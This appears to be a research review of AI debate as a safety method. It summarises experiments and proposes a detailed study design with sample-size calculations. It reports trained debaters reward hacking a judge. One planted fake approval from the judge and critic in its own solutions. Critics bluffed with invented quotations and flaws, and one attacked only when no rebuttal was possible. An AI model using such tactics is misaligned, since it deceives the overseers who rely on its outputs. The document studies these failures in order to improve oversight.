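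The number of rounds is also only a maximum, because a debate stops early if the critic and defender agree on the level of risk or start repeating themselves. Allowing a fourth round raised the cost by less than 6%, which suggests that few debates used it.

This setup differs from using debate to supervise a stronger model, because the critic and defender were no more capable than the judge and knew no more. Whether a response is harmful is also partly a matter of opinion, and the labels record what human reviewers thought. GPT-4o, a more capable judge, did better alone than the weaker judge did with debate, scoring 0.759 at about twice the cost.

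Results differ on other tasks. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested one to five rounds of feedback between two models, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, and got its best final accuracy, 79.7%, with one round. In longer exchanges, Llama-3 sometimes got stuck in a loop.

The largest reported gains from later rounds are also the hardest to trust. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), two AI judges debated their verdicts for up to three rebuttal rounds. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points from the first round to the last, while models from the same family gained at most five points. But the software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a model's first verdict, so a readable verdict in a later round would look like a changed verdict. The researchers hadn't saved the original responses,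 so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

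## When debaters are trained to win

Developers would use debate mainly to train models, and training can change how much a reply matters. In most experiments so far, researchers told models to debate but didn't train them to win. Removing the rebuttals from such a debate shows how often they change the judge's mind, but not what misleading arguments debaters would learn to make if they were trained without rebuttals.

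### How a reply can matter without changing a verdict

Irving and colleagues write that once a model has been trained through debate, it can simply answer a user's question, and "we do not need to run the debate". In their holiday example, a well-trained Alice opens with the best destination because Bob could rebut a worse one, which leaves Bob with nothing useful to add.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind follow the same principle. They keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The later turns exist to make the training reward more accurate, so even a rebuttal that is unpleasant to read is worth having if it improves the first answer.

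Suppose that before training, a model uses a trick, such as inventing the footbridge in the debate about Maria's bus, in 2% of its debates. The trick wins 70% of the time if nobody can reply and 30% of the time if somebody can, while an honest argument in the same position wins half the time. Adding a reply to this model's debates changes the result in about 0.8% of them, which most experiments would miss. But training makes a model do more of whatever wins, so the model should use the trick more and more often if nobody can reply and gradually stop using it if somebody can.

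Taking the reply away from the trained model would again make hardly any difference, even though the reply was the reason the model had stopped using the trick.

This deterrence argument works only if the reply exposes the trick in a way the judge accepts. If dishonest debaters make better use of an extra turn than honest ones, training will teach the model to exploit that turn instead.

### Training for one turn or two

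The first attempt to train language models this way left out replies. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates between copies of Claude 2 about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, whose accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Stronger debaters had no clear effect on accuracy, so the gain seems to have come from training the judge.

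Arnesen and colleagues kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had already tuned on human verdicts, and the debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. The software played out both to the end of the debate, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. An opening speech therefore scored badly if the opponent's reply damaged it, so replies could deter weak openings.

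Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on two-turn debates without giving them the correct answers, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. They then trained separate debaters for one-turn debates, and the judge was just as accurate. This suggests that the prospect of a reply did not make the two-turn debaters more honest or informative.

This is fairly direct evidence against deterrence, but the replies may have been too poor to deter anyone. In the debate about the family travelling through space, both second speeches accuse the opponent of "a misinterpretation" of a character's words, then repeat the original case and add a quotation. A judge learns little from two matching accusations. Arnesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the debaters had failed to refute each other or the judge had ignored good refutations.

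### An opponent who never replies

A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as one-turn double consultancy, because both contain one argument for each answer and no reply. The only difference is in training, where debaters were rewarded by a judge who had also read an opposing argument.

At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with the debater and the consultant. From the halfway point, it was more accurate with every saved version of the debater than with any version of the consultant. The difference was statistically significant for every version of the consultant except the final one.

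A consultant arguing alone can probably win with tactics that would look weak next to a well-supported case. Results from the two-turn models support this explanation. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

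The debaters' skills also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained against. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the original judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned what worked on one judge.

Training against an opponent can therefore improve a model's arguments even if the opponent never replies. The accuracy figures for the two-turn models show how little was left for replies to add:

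| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants in separate transcripts, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Replies and debate training together account for the last two points. The gap was wider on harder questions, which Arnesen and colleagues identified as those where an early version of the debater chose the wrong side. On these, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate and 62.0% with two consultants in one transcript. On easy questions, the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%. Replies may matter more when a question is hard, but the difference in training could also explain the wider gap.

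### Answer, critique and rebuttal in mathematics

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a much larger training experiment on competition mathematics problems. In format A, the judge reads only Alice's solution. Format AB adds Bob's critique, and ABA then adds Alice's rebuttal. In all three, the judge decides whether Alice's original answer is correct.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays the same throughout and solves about 67% of the test problems on its own. The debating model starts slightly below that level but soon overtakes the judge, so the experiment resembles people supervising an AI system that is becoming more capable than they are. The researchers used only the judge's votes for training, except in one comparison run where they trained a model directly on the correct answers.

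To detect reward hacking, they track how well the judge separates correct solutions from wrong ones, using a score called the *Matthews correlation coefficient*. Let *a* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *c* the number of wrong ones it accepts and *d* the number of correct ones it rejects. The score is

(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

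A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no connection with the truth scores 0. Suppose Alice gets 70 out of 100 problems right both early and late in training, but learns to make her wrong answers more convincing:

| Stage | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Total accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92 | 0.29 |

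Her reward has risen by a third, although she solves no more problems than before. Kenton and colleagues count a falling score as reward hacking.

In format A, the judge's score fell steadily. In AB, it stayed stable for much longer, and Alice also reached a higher peak:

| How Alice was trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| A | 72.6% |
| AB | 74.7% |
| On the correct answers | 77.3% |

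The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gain is small, at two percentage points, and comes from only three runs of A and four of AB. More importantly, Alice's accuracy declined after its peak in A but levelled off in AB. Developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked on tasks with no answer key, so they need a method that doesn't make the model worse if they train too long.

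### What Alice learned without a critic

In format A, Alice began writing comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice answers 128 because she assumes that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. Alice follows her mistake with a long run of imagined approval from Bob and the judge, including the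 words "Easy win", and the real judge accepts her answer.

With a real critic, Alice didn't develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. In one AB debate, she found a minimum using a value that the problem's conditions rule out. Bob pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another, Bob invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

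When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two separately written solutions and asked which was better, reward hacking set in faster than when the judge saw only one, so a second solution did not serve the purpose of a critique.

### When the rebuttal helped

Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage for ABA over AB. The judge was already performing well in AB, so there was little room for the rebuttal to improve its decisions.

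Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. This judge could rarely solve a problem by itself and had to rely on the debaters. The number of turns now mattered. ABA did best, followed by AB and then A, both in how reliable the judge's score remained and in Alice's accuracy on new problems. When the debate included the rebuttal, training with the weakened judge made Alice almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and only a critique.

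This is the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can improve training, but it only partly supports the deterrence argument. Against the weakened judge, Bob learned to bluff by inventing quotations from Alice's solution, accusing her of misreading the question, and using bold type and capitals. His critiques were much the same in ABA, which suggests that the prospect of a rebuttal didn't deter him. Alice responded with capitals and accusations of her own.

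The rebuttal seems to have helped mainly by getting the judge to recheck the mathematics, which made its verdicts more accurate. More accurate verdicts may then have discouraged Alice from writing bad solutions. The experiment can't separate this effect on Alice from the immediate benefit of correcting Bob's false claims.

The rewards also influenced the debaters more than their instructions did. The researchers had told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but later usually bluffed, because he got a higher reward when the judge rejected Alice's answer. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first but soon went back to solving the problems because that was an easier way to win.

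### Keeping the critic in check

Without a limit on length, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Her accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, prevented this. They applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to Bob's private reasoning. At 150 words, Bob was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy held up.

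Kenton and colleagues partly blame the speaking order, which lets Bob fit his critique to Alice's solution. They compare him to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they would accept some lying from Bob if it led to better solutions from Alice. But they had hoped for arguments about the mathematics and were disappointed that he demanded, in capitals, that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw.

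Bob also has trouble learning to persuade the judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded him for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for him to learn from. Either problem would also make extra turns less useful.

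### Selecting debaters instead of training them

Training runs are expensive, so *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould and others at the research group Arcadia Alignment, uses a cheaper substitute. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. Choosing the best-scoring solution from a small random sample imitates a small amount of training, and choosing from a larger sample imitates more. The researchers can select critiques and rebuttals in the same way.

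The experiment covered 28 problems of three kinds. On programming problems, selecting solutions that impressed the judge lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped with grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. But on formal proofs in the language Lean, a rebuttal made the judge accept more solutions while their accuracy fell.

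The extra turns did more than add text. When Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debates contained, debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more. One example suggests why the most damaging critique isn't always the best. A program used a formula to predict how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a small network. For two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. The most damaging critique said the true figure was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being right. Both the program and the critique were wrong. The true figure is 5, because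 it takes one move to reach the end of one branch and an average of four more to reach the end of the other.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, report that preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one, and conclude that Bob must train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible if a fixed critic is good enough until Alice learns how to get past it. Selection can only pick from what the model already writes, while a long training run can turn a rare trick into a habit, as it did with Alice's imaginary judges.

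### Why the results disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent experiment, also on mathematics. Debate training made solutions more accurate there too, but the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version, the critic spoke again after the proposer's rebuttal. It learned to call the solution correct at first and attack it only in this final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

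Accuracy can rise despite such a judge because training depends on how solutions compare with each other. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, Alice still does best by being correct. Arcadia Alignment likewise argues that the judge's verdicts only have to be informative on average.

Task difficulty probably explains some of the difference. The concurrent experiment used easier problems, most of which its model could already solve, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the researchers restricted the length of the model's reasoning. When most solutions are correct, a critic rewarded for every rejection has few real mistakes to find and more incentive to invent them. The critics also had several hundred words, far more than Bob's 150.

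The strength of the judge matters too, but it doesn't account for everything:

| Study | Task | Judge | Effect of adding a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Questions about a hidden story | Tuned GPT-4-Turbo | None found |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Reasons at length | None in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Cannot reason at length | Higher accuracy |
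| Arcadia Alignment | Programming and grid puzzles | Answers in one word | Higher accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Lean proofs | Answers in one word | Lower accuracy |

The rebuttal helped only judges that couldn't check much themselves. But rebuttals about Lean proofs misled the one-word judge, perhaps because it couldn't tell whether a proof would run. And when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before scoring the programming problems, the results hardly changed, so a judge that can reason may still benefit from a rebuttal.

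How often the critic attacks correct work may matter just as much. The critics in the study by Elasky and colleagues had no reason to attack correct work and seldom did, so the proposer had little to rebut. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede, and Kenton and colleagues rewarded theirs only for rejections. Late in training, roughly three quarters of Alice's answers were correct and Bob attacked nearly all of them. A judge that can check the mathematics will dismiss most of those attacks without help, but any other judge needs to hear Alice's reply.

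## The experiment that would show whether more turns help

Experiments so far have seldom varied only the number of turns. Adding a rebuttal also gives the judge more to read, more evidence and more time to think, and many of the debaters had no training for the formats being compared. An experiment on the number of turns has to separate its effect from these other factors.

The experiment could start from two proposals. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* what would make a test of debate informative. Bowman's 2023 agenda describes human-moderated debate, in which a person answers a two-choice question with help from two AI debaters. This judge gets feedback on practice questions, can check the evidence, and can stay undecided if neither side makes a good enough case.

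### Eight arms

An arm is a group of judges who all get the same kind of help. Every judge, whatever the arm, sees a question, two answers and a sheet of background facts. Each debater can quote two short passages from reference works, and software checks that the quotations are genuine.

| Arm | What the judge gets | Words of argument |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | No arguments, though some judges get the quotations | 0 |
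| Short independent arguments | 75 words for each answer, written blind | 150 |
| Long independent arguments | 150 words for each answer, written blind | 300 |
| Answer and critique | 150 words from one debater, then 150 from an opponent who has read them | 300 |
| Rebuttal | Four statements of 75 words, with the debaters taking turns | 300 |
| Cross-examination | The same, but a debater can show an earlier copy's answer in place of an argument | 300 |
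| Judge questioning | The same as rebuttal, but halfway through the judge can ask each debater a question | 300 |
| Consultancy | Four statements from one adviser, who takes two questions halfway through and defends a wrong answer half the time | 300 |

The team picks at random whether the honest debater speaks first. In cross-examination, the judge also sees how many of ten copies gave the answer shown, so a debater can't pass off a rare mistake as typical.

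Each statement is limited to 150 words because Kenton and colleagues found that critics with no limit dominated the debate. Keeping the total at 300 words slightly disadvantages the longer debates, since each statement has to be half as long. But if the rebuttals added to the total, any gain might come from the extra words.

The quotations need to match too. The team runs the rebuttal debates first and collects the four quotations from one debate on each question, and the models that write independent arguments must use the same four. Judges who read those arguments then see any evidence that the replies uncovered, so if judges still do better with replies, the arguing itself must be helping. Matching hides one benefit of replies, which is finding that evidence. To measure that benefit, a small extra group of judges can read independent arguments whose writers chose their own quotations.

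*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) used a similar control, in which agents had two rounds but didn't interact. But it measured debate quality, not whether a judge reached the right answer.

### What each comparison isolates

Eight arms make 28 pairs, but most pairs differ in several ways at once. These comparisons are the informative ones:

| Comparison | What differs | Explanation it tests |
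|---|---|---|
| Direct answering, first verdict and final verdict | A few minutes to think | More time |
| Direct answering, with and without quotations | Four quotations | More evidence |
| Short and long independent arguments | Twice as many words, with the same quotations | More text |
| Long independent arguments and answer and critique | One writer has read the other's argument | A reply |
| Answer and critique and rebuttal | The same number of words in four turns instead of two | Further replies |
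| Rebuttal and cross-examination | Debaters can question earlier copies | Questions and commitment together |
| Rebuttal and judge questioning | The judge chooses what to ask | Judge control |
| Consultancy and judge questioning | A second debater argues for the other answer | An opponent |

Each judge first gives a probability after reading only the question. In every arm, the button for the final verdict appears after three minutes and disappears after ten. Judges who get no help therefore have at least three minutes to think, and any improvement in their answers measures the effect of time alone.

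Cross-examination adds both questions and commitment, so separating their effects requires another small group. In this group, the live opponent, who has read the whole debate, answers the same questions in place of the copy. If commitment helps, judges should do better with the copy's answers than with the live opponent's.

Questions from the judge raise a similar problem. A question might help because it brings out new information, or because it clears up the judge's own confusion. A second judge who only reads the finished transcript gets the same information but can't ask questions. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate at OpenAI about how fast quantum computers can solve a type of logic problem. One layperson asked questions throughout, and several others then read the transcript. Everyone identified the honest debater. The transcript was used to rule out clues such as facial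 expressions, but the same arrangement would show whether the questions help readers as well as the person asking them.

Judges can ask two questions in each arm because earlier studies, including the one by Carro and colleagues, let them question the consultant but not the debaters. The arms therefore differ only in whether there is an opponent.

### Questions that debaters get right and judges get wrong

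Irving and Askell list nine requirements for a debate task and admit that some conflict. The researchers must know the right answer, but the wrong one must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check something, so a coin flip that only the debaters saw wouldn't work. The full argument for the right answer should also be too long to fit in the debate. If an honest debater can prove the answer in one statement, researchers can't use that question to test whether a second statement helps.

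Barnes and colleagues similarly wanted physics puzzles that debaters would reliably answer correctly, that attentive judges would often get wrong, and that the experimenters understood well enough to follow the argument.

A team could screen questions like this:

1. The debating model answers each question twenty times without a debate. The team keeps the questions it gets right at least nineteen times.
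2. Twenty laypeople answer each remaining question. The team keeps those that no more than thirteen get right, since ten would be right by guessing.
3. Experts in the subject remove any question that has a short, decisive proof or a reasonable case for the other answer.

The people in step 2 can't also serve as the direct-answering arm. Some questions will pass the screen only because those twenty people were unlucky, so new judges will do somewhat better on them. The team also shouldn't drop questions because judges did well on them with independent arguments. That would remove the questions on which a single turn works and bias the experiment in favour of longer debates.

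Stories from QuALITY are a poor choice because each extra round reveals more of the story. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Bowman's group wrote, avoids this problem. Scientists from other fields did poorly on the questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In 2023 the questions were also too hard for the debaters, since GPT-4 with a search tool got only 39% right, but they no longer are.

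Many GPQA questions depend on practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, such as the colour of an intermediate compound, and a judge can't check a fact that isn't written down anywhere. The team should keep only the questions whose deciding facts are in a reference work, and add new physics puzzles.

About a quarter of the questions should involve a term with two meanings, like "the iceberg" in the OpenAI debates. Each of these questions must still have one right answer, unlike some questions in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Only the words debaters need for their arguments should be ambiguous.

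Each of these questions has a second version that is identical except that the fact sheet defines the term. No judge sees both versions. If cross-examination works by stopping debaters from switching between meanings of the term, it should help much more when the term is undefined. If it helps equally with both versions, something else is responsible, such as the extra chance to ask for information.

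With 200 questions, the team could use 100 ordinary ones, 50 with an undefined term and their 50 twins.

### Training debaters for each format

Irving and Askell ask, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" If the debaters have had little practice, honesty may win only because nobody has found a good lie yet. The debaters therefore have to train before the team can measure how well the judges do.

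Each format needs its own debaters, because a tactic that works in one may fail in another. In the debate about Maria's bus, an honest debater who expects another turn might open with the bus times and save the walk from the station for the rebuttal. If the team then cut the debate short, Maria would never hear about the walk, and short debates would look worse than they are. A dishonest debater who has never faced a reply has had no reason to avoid claims that are easy to refute. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for one and two turns, and the same approach would work here.

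Bowman suggests rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence. Training takes too many debates for people to judge them all, so an AI would have to judge the training debates, and people would judge only the test.

Training each format until its debaters stop improving would be fairer than giving every format the same number of training steps. Kenton and colleagues found that debate took longer than the baseline to reach its best accuracy. They had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

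A steady win rate doesn't show that the debaters have stopped improving, because both may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked for improvement by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice made clear progress for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for about the first 25%. The team could use the same check to decide when to stop training. It should also run the training for each format at least three times and divide the judges among the runs, in case one run goes unusually well or badly.

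### Finding the best dishonest arguments

Training alone may not produce a convincing liar. Irving and Askell worry that people playing the dishonest side may not be practised or willing enough to lie well. AI debaters can also lie badly. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice, an AI debater, to give wrong answers, it sometimes gave itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Carro and colleagues told their debaters to keep to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

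Beating an opponent like that proves little, so the team needs people who know the subject and people who are good at building a misleading case. These may not be the same people. Bowman's group hired competitive debaters and thought law students studying litigation would have been just as good.

These experts look for dishonest arguments that win and spend the same number of hours on each format. Otherwise, the format they tried hardest to break would look the weakest. A cash prize for any tactic that works repeatedly would help, as Barnes and colleagues suggested. The dishonest debater then trains on the winning tactics, and the honest debater trains against them. The honest debater needs this training because a tactic may work only while it is new. In Liu and colleagues' study, the other side could never respond to the manipulation. After a few cycles, the experts try one last time to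 beat the fully trained honest debater.

Judges may also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the argument. In another informal game that Irving and Askell describe, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. They realised that a judge could ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, since a human liar can't invent details that fast. An AI liar probably could, so an honest player's win by this method wouldn't be evidence about AI debaters. The team should release both sides' statements after a fixed delay and remove any that mention the instructions.

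### What the judges do and what to measure

Irving and Askell suspect that debate makes judges above some threshold of ability better and judges below it worse. They compare judging to forecasting, where a short course in probability still improved people's predictions a year or two later. The judges in this experiment should therefore get some training, and the team should record each judge's ability.

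1. Candidates take a short reading test, and a computer assigns those who pass to one arm at random.
2. Each judge practises on five questions in that format and learns the right answers. The practice questions come from other subjects, because Bowman wants to know whether judging skill carries over to unfamiliar material.
3. Each judge then answers ten test questions without feedback, and earns a bonus that depends on how much probability they gave the right answers.

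Liu and colleagues made participants open the turns in order and wait before moving on, which would be sensible here too. Each judge stays in one arm because someone who has just seen a cross-examination might read the next ordinary debate more suspiciously.

The main outcome is accuracy, but the team should also measure calibration, meaning whether judges who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. Bowman would accept many undecided debates if judges were nearly always right when they did decide. In the New York debates with human debaters, judges were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of questions, which Bowman found worrying after months of practice. Confidence can still help identify which verdicts to trust. Across two of Carro and colleagues' groups, 61.3% of verdicts were right after the debate. Among the 27.6% that judges gave with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right.

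Average accuracy also doesn't show how the dishonest debater wins. If judges are right 85% of the time, the dishonest debater might be fooling 15% of judges on every question, or every judge on 15% of the questions. The second case is worse in training, because a model would learn that lying always wins on those questions. The team should report how many questions the dishonest debater wins more than half the time, and how often the experts' best tactic wins.

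Judge time matters because human judges are expensive. The word limits keep reading time similar across the longer debates, but judges also need time to think of questions. If judging a debate with judge questioning takes twice as long as judging a critique, a developer could get two people's verdicts on the critique for the same money.

The last outcome is whether judging accuracy falls with further training. Once the debaters stop improving, the team doubles their total training time, saving versions along the way. A fixed AI judge rates debates from every version, and people judge debates from the final version. A fall in accuracy would suggest that the debaters are learning the judge's weaknesses.

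The team should test the AI judge's instructions before relying on the judge. Elasky and colleagues looked at debates where their judge accepted a solution after the critique and then rejected it after the rebuttals. The judge often invented a counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes, even though both debaters agreed about the solution.

### How many judges the experiment needs

Suppose judges are right a fraction *p*₁ of the time in one arm and *p*₂ in another, and *p̄* is the average of the two. The number of independent judgments that each arm needs is

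*n* = (1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.8416 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided 5% test, which finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.8416 comes from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 75% to 80%, the formula gives

*n* = (1.1575 + 0.4961)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,094.

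Detecting a rise from 75% to 85% takes only 250 judgments per arm. Small groups can miss even large effects. Two groups of 92 people, each the size of Carro and colleagues' main debate group, could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 70%, but not a much smaller one.

Ten judgments from one person aren't independent, because a careful judge tends to do well on all ten. If each judge makes *m* judgments and the correlation between them is *r*, the team has to multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten judgments and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The 0.05 is a guess that a pilot study should check, since a correlation of 0.2 would raise the multiplier to 2.8.

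The experiment also has four main comparisons. One compares answer-and-critique with long independent arguments, and the other three compare rebuttal, cross-examination and judge questioning each with answer-and-critique. Testing four differences at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%. The Holm correction accounts for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 1.25%, the next below 1.67%, and so on. Each arm needs 1,555 independent judgments to keep 80% power at the strictest threshold.

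| Rise to detect | Independent judgments per arm | Judgments at ten per judge | Judges per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 85% | 250 | 363 | 37 |
| 75% to 80% | 1,094 | 1,587 | 159 |
| 75% to 80%, with four main comparisons | 1,555 | 2,255 | 226 |

The five arms in the main comparisons need 226 judges each. Direct answering with quotations also needs 226, because the team may need to show that arguments add nothing to it. The other arms and the small extra groups can have 37 each, which is enough to detect a ten-point difference. Judging the final versions of the debaters in the five main arms takes five more groups of 37. The total is 1,763 judges. If each judge spends up to ten minutes on each of fifteen questions, at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, the judges would cost at most about $79,000 before bonuses. Training the debaters could easily cost more.

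Verdicts on the same transcript are also correlated. With 200 questions, each main arm has about eleven verdicts per question. If all eleven judges read the same debate and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier would be 3. The team can avoid most of this by generating a new debate for every judge, which is inexpensive with AI debaters. It should still allow for differences between questions, as Elasky and colleagues did by repeatedly resampling their tasks to see how much the result varied.

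Only a quarter of the judgments, about 565 per arm, are on the ambiguous questions. If cross-examination raises accuracy on them by about seven points, the experiment should detect it. To show that cross-examination helps more on these questions than on their twins, the experiment would need a difference of about ten points between the two gains.

### How to show that extra turns add nothing

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two formats work equally well. Carro and colleagues tested whether reading a debate also helps people answer a related question that the debate didn't cover. Accuracy on the related question was 0.8 points higher than on the debated one, which they took as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the confidence interval ran from 13.3 points lower to 15.0 points higher, so the benefit could have disappeared completely.

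An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the formats differ by enough to matter. The team first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, for example five percentage points. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the longer format is at least five points better and one to rule out that it is at least five points worse. If the tests rule out both at the 5% level, the team can say that the formats are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

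If judges are right 80% of the time with both formats, an equivalence test with a five-point margin and 80% power needs about 1,097 independent judgments per arm. Detecting a five-point rise takes almost the same number. A three-point margin for equivalence would need about 3,045 per arm.

With 226 judges per arm, the 90% interval would extend about 2.5 points either side of the measured difference. If rebuttals appeared to add one point, the interval would run from −1.5 to +3.5, and the team could conclude that rebuttals make no important difference. If they appeared to add three points, it would run from +0.5 to +5.5. The upper end would then be too high to show equivalence, and the gain would be too small to pass the strictest Holm threshold, so the team would need more judges.

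### Which results would favour which format

The team should publish its decision rules before collecting data, as Liu and colleagues did with their hypotheses. Otherwise the team will be tempted to treat whichever comparison favours longer debates as the important one.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Judges do better with rebuttal, cross-examination or judge questioning than with answer and critique, after the Holm correction | Multi-turn debate in that form |
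| Judges do better with answer and critique than with long independent arguments, and all three longer formats are equivalent to it | A single critique |
| Answer and critique and all three longer formats are equivalent to long independent arguments | Neither, because replies add nothing |
| Long independent arguments and every format with replies are equivalent to direct answering with quotations | Neither, because judges need only the evidence |
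| The longer formats are equivalent to a single critique at first, but accuracy falls at least ten points less with further training | Multi-turn debate for training, and a single critique for checking individual answers |
| Any other pattern | No conclusion without more judges |

A format should also fail, whatever its average accuracy, if the experts find a dishonest tactic that wins most of the time on many questions, because AI debaters would probably learn the same tactic eventually in training.

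If cross-examination wins, the team can check whether commitment is the reason. It probably is if the gain is larger when the term is undefined and shrinks when the live opponent answers instead of the copy.

These rules compare formats with each other and don't require any of them to reach a fixed standard, such as the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for. Irving and Askell argue that if one kind of debate is reliably better than another, that ranking is more likely to hold for future AI systems than any particular accuracy figure. They would also welcome a negative result. They expect alignment to get harder as AI systems become more capable, so they think a negative result is more likely than a positive one to hold for future systems.
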